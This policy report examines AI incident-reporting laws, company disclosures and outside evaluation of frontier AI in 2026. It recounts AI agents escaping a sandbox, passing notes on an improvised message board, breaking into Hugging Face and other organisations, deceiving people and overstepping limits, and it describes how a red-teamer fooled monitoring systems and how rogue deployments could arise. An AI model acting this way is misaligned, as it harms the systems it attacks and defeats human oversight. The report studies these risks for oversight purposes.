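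An attack can fall outside the definition too. In July 2026, according to CNA, OpenAI said that its agents had bypassed internal controls, reached the open internet and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California's list of dangers includes unsupervised cyberattacks, but Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) points out that no incident the leading companies have disclosed has caused more than $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. The duty to report would therefore depend on whether the agents had deceived OpenAI and how much that raised the risk, which OpenAI would be the first to judge.

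California's legislators wrote that incident reports would help the government respond if dangerous capabilities emerged. But the law's definition of an incident doesn't include a new capability, however dangerous it is.

### Models that only the company uses

The summaries of internal-use risk, the most novel part of the state laws, partly fill this gap. Before 2026, a company could use a powerful model internally for a year without telling any American authority. Now a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of the catastrophic risks of using its models internally. It must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule if it informs the office in writing.

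The word "any" means that the company has to summarise only the assessments it has made. The duty to make them comes indirectly from the framework, which the company writes itself and which must describe how it assesses and manages the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. The California State Assembly analysis notes that the bill sets no particular standards and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they deal with catastrophic risks. A company with a careful framework will therefore have much more to report than one with a vague framework.

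Filing a summary every three months can also be too slow. If Anthropic had filed one on 23 February 2026, the day before it began using Mythos Preview internally, the next would not have been due until 23 May. That is 46 days after Anthropic voluntarily published the system card, so the public would have been informed before the law required Anthropic to inform a state office.

Few people see the summaries, because SB 53 exempts them from public records requests and limits access to staff with a specific need to know. CalMatters (2025) reported that state legislators and the governor would receive incident reports, possibly with trade secrets removed. The statute allows officials to pass those reports on but doesn't require it, and it has no equivalent provision for internal-use summaries. From January 2027 the office must also send the legislature and governor an anonymised yearly report,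 but only on incidents. A California legislator who relied on these channels might never learn what a summary contained.

New York's version is better designed. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lets the state office share the summaries with other government bodies, and companies must file them at least every three months unless the office agrees to a longer interval. From 2028, the office must also send a yearly report to legislative leaders and the heads of two committees, which can include anything the office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. But the law covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, so a company could avoid it by keeping an internal model on computers in other states and limiting its use to staff there.

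Illinois adds a check on whether companies follow their own rules. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The developer and auditor can't have a financial stake in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The auditor can read the unredacted versions of published documents, and the company must publish a redacted copy of the audit within 30 days of receiving it. Since the company's framework must cover internal use, the audit should show whether the company made the assessments it promised. It won't necessarily show whether the model is safe, because the auditor checks compliance with the framework and the company chooses the safety thresholds.

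The EU's position is the least clear. The AI Act doesn't apply to research and development before a model goes on the market. But a company must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the systemic-risk threshold, or of knowing that it will, which can be before training ends. One of the Act's recitals (non-binding explanatory passages) says that the rules shouldn't apply to models used purely for internal processes, if those processes aren't essential to a product and don't affect people's rights, but also that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant rules. A lawyer could therefore argue either way about whether the rules cover a model that a company never intends to sell. Companies that sign the Code promise to assess risks throughout a model's life, including during development, but the full report on a model is due only when they are about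 to put it on the market.

California's system has been running since January 2026, but the public has learned almost nothing from it. *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, a page about the law from the state's emergency office (Cal OES), links to a portal where companies can submit both kinds of report confidentially. The page doesn't give the number of reports received or name the companies that sent them, so the public can't tell from it whether Anthropic filed anything about Mythos Preview, or whether any company has filed at all.

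### The federal gap

No federal statute generally requires an AI company to disclose alarming behaviour or capabilities that have not yet caused concrete harm. CNA reviewed the federal and state laws that might still apply, and each applies only if something else has also happened.

The Securities and Exchange Commission requires a public company to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. Anthropic was still preparing to sell shares to the public in November 2026, so this rule did not yet apply to it. Even for public companies, discovering that a model can hack banks is not a cybersecurity incident, at least until someone uses the model to do it.

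All 50 states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain personal data. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that misleads consumers about the safety of its products, for example by hiding a known weakness. The Justice Department could try to use fraud or hacking laws if a company recklessly let its AI do something that would be a crime if a person did it. These laws may deter companies from lying, and they help punish misconduct afterwards, but none gives officials early notice of a new capability.

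The state laws partly make up for this, because the main American companies are large enough to fall under them. But the confidential reports go to state offices, which have no authority over national defence or export controls. California and Illinois allow officials to forward incident reports to the federal government, and New York allows its office to forward incident reports and summaries to other government bodies, but none of the three states requires it.

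### Four federal proposals

By December 2026 members of Congress had introduced several bills to close the gap, and Anthropic had written its own, but none had become law. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control both houses of the next Congress but not the White House, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) calls the scope and timing of any new law uncertain.

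Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act on 25 June. According to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026), developers would have seven days to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Department. The department would then have 48 hours to tell congressional leaders and the relevant committee chairs about the most serious incidents. If the 48 hours began when the department received the report, Congress could learn of such an incident within nine days of its discovery.

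This is the closest of the four to an early-warning law, because a developer would have to report a dangerous capability even if nobody had been hurt. But the Commerce Department would decide which models to cover and would set the reporting thresholds in consultation with developers and other experts. Those rules haven't been written yet, and they could make the law strong or nearly useless.

The FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced in June, is broader. It would require incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments, according to Crowell & Moring. It would also let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's development, release or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". None of the state laws grants such a power. To use it on an internal model, the secretary would have to learn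 about the model early enough, so the power depends on the reporting rules.

Representative Lori Trahan, Obernolte's Democratic co-author, was rewriting the bill in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) summarises a Politico report that her version would require more incident reporting, as well as disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. It would override only state laws that are less strict. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him. If enacted, her version could be the first federal law to require companies to disclose how much AI is speeding up AI research.

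The American AI Security Act would instead require a government review before release. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on 10 November. According to MeriTalk, developers would have to give the NSA access to a model, along with information about its training and safety tests, before first releasing it and again after major changes. The NSA would have 30 days, with a possible extension of 30 more, to check whether the model has serious cyber capabilities or could help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The company would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations, but could release the model if the government missed its deadline.

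Gottheimer argues that outside testing groups lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. He is probably right about classified threats. But his bill would do little about a model that stays inside the company, because its duty begins when the company wants to release the model.

Anthropic's draft bill, which it shared privately with members of Congress, builds on a policy framework it published in June. The framework would apply to developers of very large models if their yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their yearly spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion. Because of the spending test, a company that stopped selling its best models and used them only for research could still be covered. According to Baker Botts, developers would report major safety incidents to the Commerce Department and publish reports on new models. Registered outside evaluators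 would regularly review each developer and would have 72 hours to report any "imminent enumerated risk".

Under the bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would also have to persuade a federal judge in Washington. The bill would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. If the final version removed the states' summaries of internal-use risk without replacing them, outsiders could know less than they are entitled to know now. Anthropic has an interest in the outcome, though so far it has disclosed more than current law requires.

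Crowell & Moring's survey of what the new Congress may consider includes two other proposals that go further. A framework from Senator Maria Cantwell would require prompt reports of dangerous cyber capabilities, loss of control over agents and "unsafe recursive self-improvement". The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would pause advanced AI development until a new federal safety agency existed.

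### Objections to mandatory reporting

Critics warned that New York's law could slow innovation and fragment national policy, according to TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*, written while the bill awaited the governor's signature. The concern about fragmentation has some basis, because even the amended law adds another distinct state standard. New York requires incident reports within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

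But a company can satisfy both deadlines by meeting the earlier one, and the definitions of an incident are almost the same. All three laws also provide for accepting an equivalent federal reporting system if one is ever created. The remaining differences are a good reason for Congress to pass a good federal law, but a rather weak reason to have no reporting until it does.

Reporting is also unlikely to slow these companies much. The laws don't require them to get permission to train or release a model. A company that already writes a system card has done most of the work for the public report, and a quarterly summary of existing assessments should take a few people a few days. Illinois's audits will cost more, because auditors will need time and access. That cost could be hard on a small laboratory, so the states exempt companies with less than $500 million in revenue from most of the duties.

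Another objection is that a duty to report gives companies a reason not to look for risks. If a company has to summarise any assessment of catastrophic risk, its lawyers may prefer that staff make fewer assessments or call them something else. The laws discourage this by requiring large developers to follow their own frameworks, and Illinois will have auditors check that they do. California and Illinois also protect certain employees who report dangers. But nothing in the state laws prevents a company from writing an undemanding framework and complying with it fully.

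Legislators also find it hard to define what companies must report. Hochul objected to vagueness in the first version of RAISE, but the amended law still relies on phrases such as "materially increased catastrophic risk", which two honest companies could interpret differently. Moran's bill would leave the details to the Commerce Department, which could revise its thresholds more quickly than Congress can amend a law. This is useful because models change fast, but it also gives companies another chance to argue for thresholds they won't reach.

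The hardest objection to answer is that the recipients of these reports can't do much. California's emergency office has no power under SB 53 to order a company to stop using a model internally, and the law doesn't require it to employ anyone who could evaluate an AI company's risk assessment. If an alarming summary arrived, the office could ask questions and perhaps alert other officials. Reporting is still useful, since somebody outside the company would know about the risk, and the attorney general could sue over a materially misleading report. But a reporting law is much more useful if somebody has the expertise to understand the reports and the authority to act on them.

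### A model that does most of the research

Suppose that on 1 February 2027 a company in San Francisco realises that an unreleased model is doing most of the company's research. Nobody has been hurt, the model hasn't deceived anyone, and the company has no plans to release it. The company is a large developer under the state laws and trained the model with more than 10^26 calculations. Staff in its New York and Chicago offices also use the model. The company sells older models in Europe and has signed the EU's Code of Practice.

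The table shows whom the company would have to tell because of this discovery. The last five rows cover proposals, treated as if they were already law in their current form.

| Law or proposal | Who must be told | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services, if the company's assessment of the model counts as a catastrophic-risk assessment | About 1 May, or later if the company has set a longer schedule |
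| New York RAISE Act | The state's AI office, on the same condition | About 1 May, or later if the office has agreed |
| Illinois SB 315 | The state emergency agency, on the same condition | About 1 May, or later if the agency has agreed |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Probably nobody | None |
| Existing federal law | Nobody | None |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | The Commerce Department, if its rules treat research automation as a dangerous capability; then congressional leaders, if it is serious enough | 8 February for the department, about 10 February for Congress |
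| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Probably nobody at first, though auditors might find out later | Depends on the audit |
| FRONTIER Act, as Trahan would rewrite it | Whoever receives the disclosures on recursive self-improvement | Not settled |
| American AI Security Act | Nobody, until the company prepares to release the model | Before release |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Nobody, unless an evaluator sees an imminent risk of a listed kind | 72 hours, for the evaluator |

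The condition in the first three rows matters most. The states' lists of dangers do not include a model doing research, so the company could argue that it has discovered a very productive tool and has no catastrophic risk to assess. The counterargument is that a model doing most of the research has many chances to evade its developer's control, perhaps by sabotaging the research or influencing how the company trains its successor. I expect a company like Anthropic, whose safety policy has a threshold for research acceleration, would find it hard to leave this out, while a company without such a threshold could do so more easily.

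The Commission might already know that the model exists, because companies must separately notify it when a model crosses the computing threshold. The company could have sent that notice months earlier, and the discovery on 1 February wouldn't require a new one. The Commission would know that the company had a large model but not that the model had taken over most of the research.

The public and state legislators would have no right to hear about any of this. The company would not have to publish a report on the model, because all three states require one only when a company makes a model available to a third party for use, and lending it to outside evaluators doesn't count. The company could stay silent, but it could not make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If the model doubled the pace of research, the company would make as much progress in the three months before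 its summary was due as it previously made in about six.

The law would require much faster warnings if the facts were slightly different. If the model deceived its overseers in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, the company would have to tell New York and Illinois within 72 hours and California within 15 days. If the company gave even one customer access to the model, it would have to publish a report on it by that day. If the discovery led the company to loosen its own safety thresholds, it would have to publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days, and an attentive journalist might learn of the model that way before any legislator did.

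New York may be able to close part of the gap without another statute. RAISE allows the state's AI office to consider additional reporting requirements that serve the law's purpose. The office could, for example, require a company to give notice within 72 hours of concluding that an internal model has crossed a threshold in its own framework. The company would still set its own threshold and might challenge the rule in court, but New York officials would hear of the discovery by 4 February instead of 1 May.

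## What do companies publish by choice, and what can evaluators and academics check?

Companies publish far more about their models than the law requires. For example, no law required Anthropic to reveal that Mythos Preview had posted its escape method online. But a company that publishes by choice can leave things out or stop publishing. Anthropic's legislative proposal, *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), warned that developers could withdraw their voluntary disclosures as models became more powerful. State laws have since made some of these disclosures compulsory, but only in outline.

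### Frameworks, system cards and risk reports

A safety framework sets out in advance which dangerous capabilities a company will test for and what it will do if it finds them. METR introduced the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks companies had published by December 2025. In all twelve, the company promised safeguards on released models. Nine set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, eight described when the company would stop developing a model, and only seven committed the company to testing its models hard enough to bring out their full abilities.

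METR lists six of the twelve frameworks as covering AI that automates AI research. Meta's and xAI's did not. If a company with a framework like theirs found that a model was doing most of the company's research, the framework would have no threshold for that. OpenAI's framework covered this risk and was also stricter about unreleased models. If a model reached the "critical" level, the framework required safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never planned to release the model.

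Companies usually publish a system card when they release a model, so a model that stays inside the company may never get one. Risk reports also cover internal models, but they go out of date quickly.

Anthropic's second risk report, published on 14 August 2026, runs to 186 pages and covers February to July, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic rated none of its four categories of risk above "low", but it raised misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also revised its assessment of known chemical and biological weapons because it had found an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that catch dangerous requests. The February report did not disclose this gap because Anthropic had not yet noticed it.

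The August report did not include hacking among the main risks, although it was Mythos Preview's most striking ability. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi found this odd but acknowledged the argument that cyberattacks alone might not be catastrophic enough. The post also points out that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, could have requested an external review of the report but had not.

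### One claim, from test to conclusion

In its first risk report, in February 2026, Anthropic concluded that automated AI research posed little risk. The table traces the argument for that claim.

| Step | What a member of the public could check |
|---|---|
| Anthropic tests its models on AI research tasks | Very little, because the tests are internal and nobody else can rerun them |
| Anthropic asks staff how much the models help them | The results it cites, but not the full questions or answers |
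| Anthropic monitors its own research for signs of acceleration | Only its summary of what it found |
| Anthropic concludes that the risk is low | Whether the conclusion follows from the evidence it describes |

When METR reviewed this argument, it could question Anthropic directly, and it says the company answered more than two dozen of its questions. METR explains in its review that it had doubts about the survey partly because its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers (neither too confident nor too cautious) from surveys of this kind.

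Any careful reader without special access could have raised METR's other objection, that AI could speed up research a great deal before automating all of it.

By August the first step had become weaker too. Models now did so well on Anthropic's best research tests that these could no longer show a model was too weak to be dangerous. Anthropic kept its rating at "low", though, according to rud.is, with noticeably less conviction. METR's review of this section found that the public version understated how fast research was accelerating. METR's *Updates* dates that review to 5 November, 83 days after the report came out, so for nearly three months a legislator relying on the public version would have had no independent correction.

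### Evaluation by invitation

METR can test an unreleased model only if the company lets it. METR usually designs its own tests, but the company decides which models to share, for how long, and with how much information about how it built them.

An evaluator can sometimes vouch for text that the public can't read. METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic was still revising the public version, so METR compared two drafts and promised to update its review if later changes affected its opinions. Readers still had to trust METR, but METR has much less to gain than Anthropic from a favourable verdict.

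Companies usually control at least part of what evaluators publish, as Anthropic and OpenAI did with METR's reports. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight over what* describes a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. The restriction protects trade secrets, but it can also let the company remove the reasons for an unwelcome conclusion.

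In a pilot in July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's system for monitoring AI agents. OpenAI set tight terms. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers on site, and that they worked on OpenAI devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose any redactions. They found several vulnerabilities, and OpenAI told them it had fixed all of those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

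Companies have some reason to be careful about what information they let evaluators keep. In 2026 attackers stole a key that METR used to access public models and later probed its systems, though METR believes they got no sensitive information.

METR depends on AI companies more for access than for money. METR's *Featured Research* says that it accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, although companies give it free use of their models. METR also raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it could withstand the loss of a company's goodwill financially, but it could not easily do without access to that company's models. Other evaluators may have less money. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University quoted in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), asks who will pay for this work and doubts that it can last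 without a viable business model.

### Government testers

Governments have tested models before release since at least 2024. The UK AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute (AISI), tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its June 2024 launch and shared the results with the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI. Two months later, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US institute access to major new models before and after release, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes the company's agreements with both institutes as voluntary.

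The testers can find serious flaws. TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI* relays OpenAI's account of tests in 2025 on ChatGPT Agent, a model that could use a computer. CAISI found two new vulnerabilities that, under certain conditions, could have let an attacker impersonate a user or access system resources. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. AISI tested for biological misuse, with access to the models' chain of thought and to versions with some safeguards removed. It sent OpenAI more than a dozen vulnerability reports.

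This work was useful, and both institutes had better access than most outsiders. But it was mainly aimed at making a product safer, and the public learned about it largely from the company that made the product. Under a voluntary agreement, testers who find a flaw in a safeguard can tell the company how to fix it, but they have no obvious next step if they think the company shouldn't have built the model at all.

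The executive order of 2 June 2026 kept American testing voluntary, as MeriTalk notes, and allowed up to 30 days for it before a model goes to other trusted partners. If the order had been in force that spring and Anthropic had offered the full 30 days for Mythos Preview, testing would have started around 8 March, 12 days after internal use began. Officials would have known about the model a month before the public. But with CAISI's public reports paused, their findings might never have reached anyone else.

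### One assessment of four companies

Most evaluations examine one model shortly before its release. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) instead proposed regular assessments of whether the frontier AI industry as a whole posed a significant near-term risk of losing control of its systems. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI agreed to take part in a pilot. The law firm Neal & Leroy, which advised METR, explains that METR tested each company's models and reviewed unpublished information about their capabilities, alignment and controls. METR then wrote a private report for each company and a public report of more than 300 pages about all four.

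METR published the public report on 19 May 2026. It covered February and March, so the evidence from that period was at least seven weeks old. METR studied the companies' most capable internal models and asked whether AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It divided the question into three parts.

The first part was whether the agents were capable enough, which METR assessed using six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and information about how the companies themselves used agents. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents could complete software projects that would take a human expert days or weeks, if progress was easy to verify. They were much worse at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent.

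The second was whether agents would try. When they faced hard tasks, they routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish or appear to finish. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no case in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

The third was whether anyone would stop them. A METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic acting as a hostile AI, and disabled or fooled the monitoring systems with modest effort. However, the monitors did not have access to the researcher's notes. A model of that time would have needed to write out its reasoning, and METR thinks monitors with access to that reasoning would have caught the plan almost immediately.

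METR concluded that agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it going if the company had seriously tried to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

These conclusions are more useful to a legislator than those in most system cards, because they cover four companies and describe what would probably go wrong first. The reassuring ones depend on models continuing to reason in words that people can read. METR ran its own experiments on this, but it also relied on the companies' statements that they had not deliberately trained the reasoning to look legible and that their models used no hidden form of reasoning. If one of those statements was mistaken, the monitors could be much weaker than METR thought.

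In *Total research transparency would be nice*, an essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence, a METR researcher who ran the process complains that evaluators have to justify in advance how each piece of information they want to publish bears on misalignment. METR therefore had to decide on its argument before seeing the evidence, and then write questions that were obviously relevant. It could ask whether a model used a particular worrying design, but it could not ask a company to describe its training process in detail, even though the answer might have revealed a problem nobody had thought of. A friend of the researcher compared this to checking a building's security without the blueprints, by asking the owners whether they knew of any unlocked doors.

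Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers before they came back. For months, only a few people at METR could see and discuss all of the material. When a wider group could do so, they raised a series of new considerations. The man who tested Anthropic's monitors couldn't tell his own manager how the exercise was going.

The researcher's preferred alternative in the essay is to let anyone see almost anything an AI researcher can see, apart from model weights and customer data. The researcher admits that this would destroy very valuable trade secrets and give up much of the American lead over China. It would also help rivals much more than the disclosures in earlier proposals. A more realistic improvement is to let evaluators look at anything in private and argue about relevance only when they want to publish. They would still face redactions, but they could discover problems they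 hadn't thought to ask about.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each said they would take in embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with roughly the access of an employee. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said days later that they should have "editorial independence".

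On 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to Reuters' sources. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't asking to approve whole reports. The companies feared that evaluators would carry secrets to competitors. One idea was to stop anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. That would protect secrets but make it harder to compare companies.

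Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on 15 October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. The access excluded customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can demand narrow redactions, which METR may criticise in public without revealing the redacted material.

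Anthropic gives other evaluators less freedom. It is developing three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that is reviewing part of the August risk report, is in that tier. Evaluators in the second tier will see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. METR is the only evaluator known to have third-tier access.

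Anthropic named Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic pays for that work directly and already ran a joint business group with Accenture, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess, a standard Accenture probably wouldn't meet.

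The White House endorsed outside evaluation on 29 September, when Trump and executives of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that the accord is voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers. A company monitors its models and controls what they can do, an internal team checks that the controls work, an external auditor or evaluator checks again, and an independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure the problems are fixed. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, but the accord names no common auditor and prescribes no testing method, so two companies could both comply even if one's evaluation was much more thorough than the other's.

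OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. It linked the agreements to the accord in a blog post quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The table compares the agreements with METR's arrangement at Anthropic.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and the company's practices | No access to customer data, legally privileged information or model design |
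| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Four months; OpenAI approves which staff it may talk to |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) | One training run; a broader study of monitoring is not yet agreed |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results about internal-only models |
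| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly advises OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some findings |

OpenAI's evaluators will get training data, source code and unreleased models, which is far more than most outsiders see but less than the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an unapproved employee approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation, so an employee with a serious worry may well decide to keep quiet.

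Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can say that OpenAI refused to confirm something, which gives OpenAI a reason not to refuse too often. Redactions are allowed for confidential information but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The post welcomes the agreements because OpenAI signed them voluntarily, but points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

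OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that an independent investigation wouldn't give OpenAI the final say over so much of what the evaluators examine. Mother Jones' parent company is suing OpenAI. Anthropic also chooses its own evaluators, so by a strict standard neither company has accepted fully independent scrutiny.

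By December 2026, Anthropic had mostly kept its promise to METR, and OpenAI had started a narrower pilot. METR's November review of Anthropic is good evidence that deep access can change what the public knows. But the review took METR 11 weeks, so it must have begun by about 20 August, before either company made its September promise. The first reports from OpenAI's evaluators will be a better test of those promises. Outside evaluation is only one of the accord's four layers, and outsiders will find it much harder to tell whether a board committee is doing its job.

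### What universities can get

A university researcher has much less access than an embedded evaluator. Anyone can pay to use a released model, and researchers can download open-weight models and study how they work inside, but they learn little this way about the newest model inside a company. Companies sometimes invite academics to test unreleased models, but the state laws give academics no right to do so.

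METR has published a collection of incidents involving AI agents, sorted by how far each agent overstepped its limits and how much it tried to hide this. Academics can use it to study what kinds of misconduct occur, but not how common they are, because the incidents, which come from company reports and METR's own tests, are not a random sample. METR has also released Hawk, its software for running evaluations on a large scale, and at least one government unit uses it.

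In late November OpenAI released data on the perplexity of its models over time. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. It can still show progress after models answer every question on many benchmarks correctly. Independent researchers could use such data to check whether progress is speeding up, but they would have to trust that OpenAI measured every model the same way and left none out.

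Researchers who test models have incomplete legal protection. Someone who tries to get a model to help with an attack may break the company's terms of use and lose their account, even if they intend to report the flaw. For a few subjects, such as nuclear secrets, they could also be committing a crime. A company can reduce the first risk by offering a safe harbour, a promise not to ban or sue people who test its models in good faith. It can't permit anyone to break the criminal law, so legislators would have to deal with the risk of prosecution.

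Academics have more influence when they combine the evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, for example, gives governments a review that no AI company controls, but its authors can assess only the evidence they can get. The report came out in early February 2026, a few weeks before Anthropic began using Mythos Preview internally, and soon needed updating. Shorter, more frequent reviews would help. So would confidential briefings from companies, if the authors remained free to disagree with the companies in public.

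### What a grade leaves out

A legislator with no time to read hundreds of pages might prefer a score. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, grades companies in six areas in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). Anthropic got the highest overall grade and came first in five of the six areas, partly because of its relatively strong transparency. OpenAI led in risk assessment because it ran a broader set of tests and worked with a range of external testers. xAI of the United States, DeepSeek of China and Mistral of France all failed, and Mistral came last.

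These grades cover safety as a whole, including transparency, but they don't measure how dangerous a company's models are. A company with a weak model and no published safety tests could get a lower grade than one that documents a much more dangerous model in detail.

A company can also rise in the rankings without improving. Meta rose from sixth to fourth while xAI fell from fourth to seventh, and xAI's fall alone would have moved Meta up to fifth. The underlying grades are a better guide to whether a company has improved.

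Grades also can't establish that what a company publishes is correct. Anthropic received the highest grade in July, and in August it published the risk report that METR later found to understate the pace of its research. Anthropic may still have deserved that grade, because it let METR investigate and publish the criticism. But a legislator who took the grade as a guarantee of accuracy would have been misled. A single overall grade also doesn't show how long a company waited before telling anyone outside about a danger.

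## How long did warnings take to get out in 2026?

The public waited three months or longer to hear about several serious AI incidents in 2026. The table gives dates for five incidents, with disclosure delays in brackets. Delays are counted in days from the start of the event, with a range where only the month is available. Companies may well know some of the dates marked "unknown".

| Incident | Event begins | Company finds out | Company tells victims or a government | Public finds out | Independent account |
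|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July (9) | 20 July (9) | 16 July from Hugging Face (5); 21 July from OpenAI (10) | 26 August (46) |
| OpenAI agents take over a German wiki | 24 May | Unknown, possibly by 22 June (29) | European Commission, by 7 September (106 at most) | 4 September from the press (103); 5 September from OpenAI (104) | 4 September (103) |
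| Anthropic models breach three organisations | April | Unknown | Unknown | 30 July (91–120) | Unknown |
| OpenAI agent enters an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | Unknown | 10 September (84) | Unknown | Unknown |
| Incident involving Google's Gemini | May | Unknown | Unknown | September, after a press report (93–152) | Unknown |

OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack ten days after the attack began, but Hugging Face had already announced that somebody's AI agents had broken in. Anthropic disclosed breaches by its Claude models nine days after OpenAI's admission, which may have prompted Anthropic to search its records, though that is a guess. Those breaches happened during misconfigured security tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). It took 84 days for the Australian government to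 learn that an OpenAI agent had got into a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The attack began during an internal test of how well OpenAI's models could hack. OpenAI had switched off some of their safeguards and relied on a sandbox to keep the models off the internet. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and a few ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

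In its technical report, OpenAI describes warning signs going back to the spring. On 12 May an agent in training left a request on an internal server for a file it needed. Other agents found such notes and added their own, turning the server into an improvised message board. By 26 May agents had used a flaw in the server to reach the internet. Around the same time, 46 days before the attack, a team inside OpenAI noticed some forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board.

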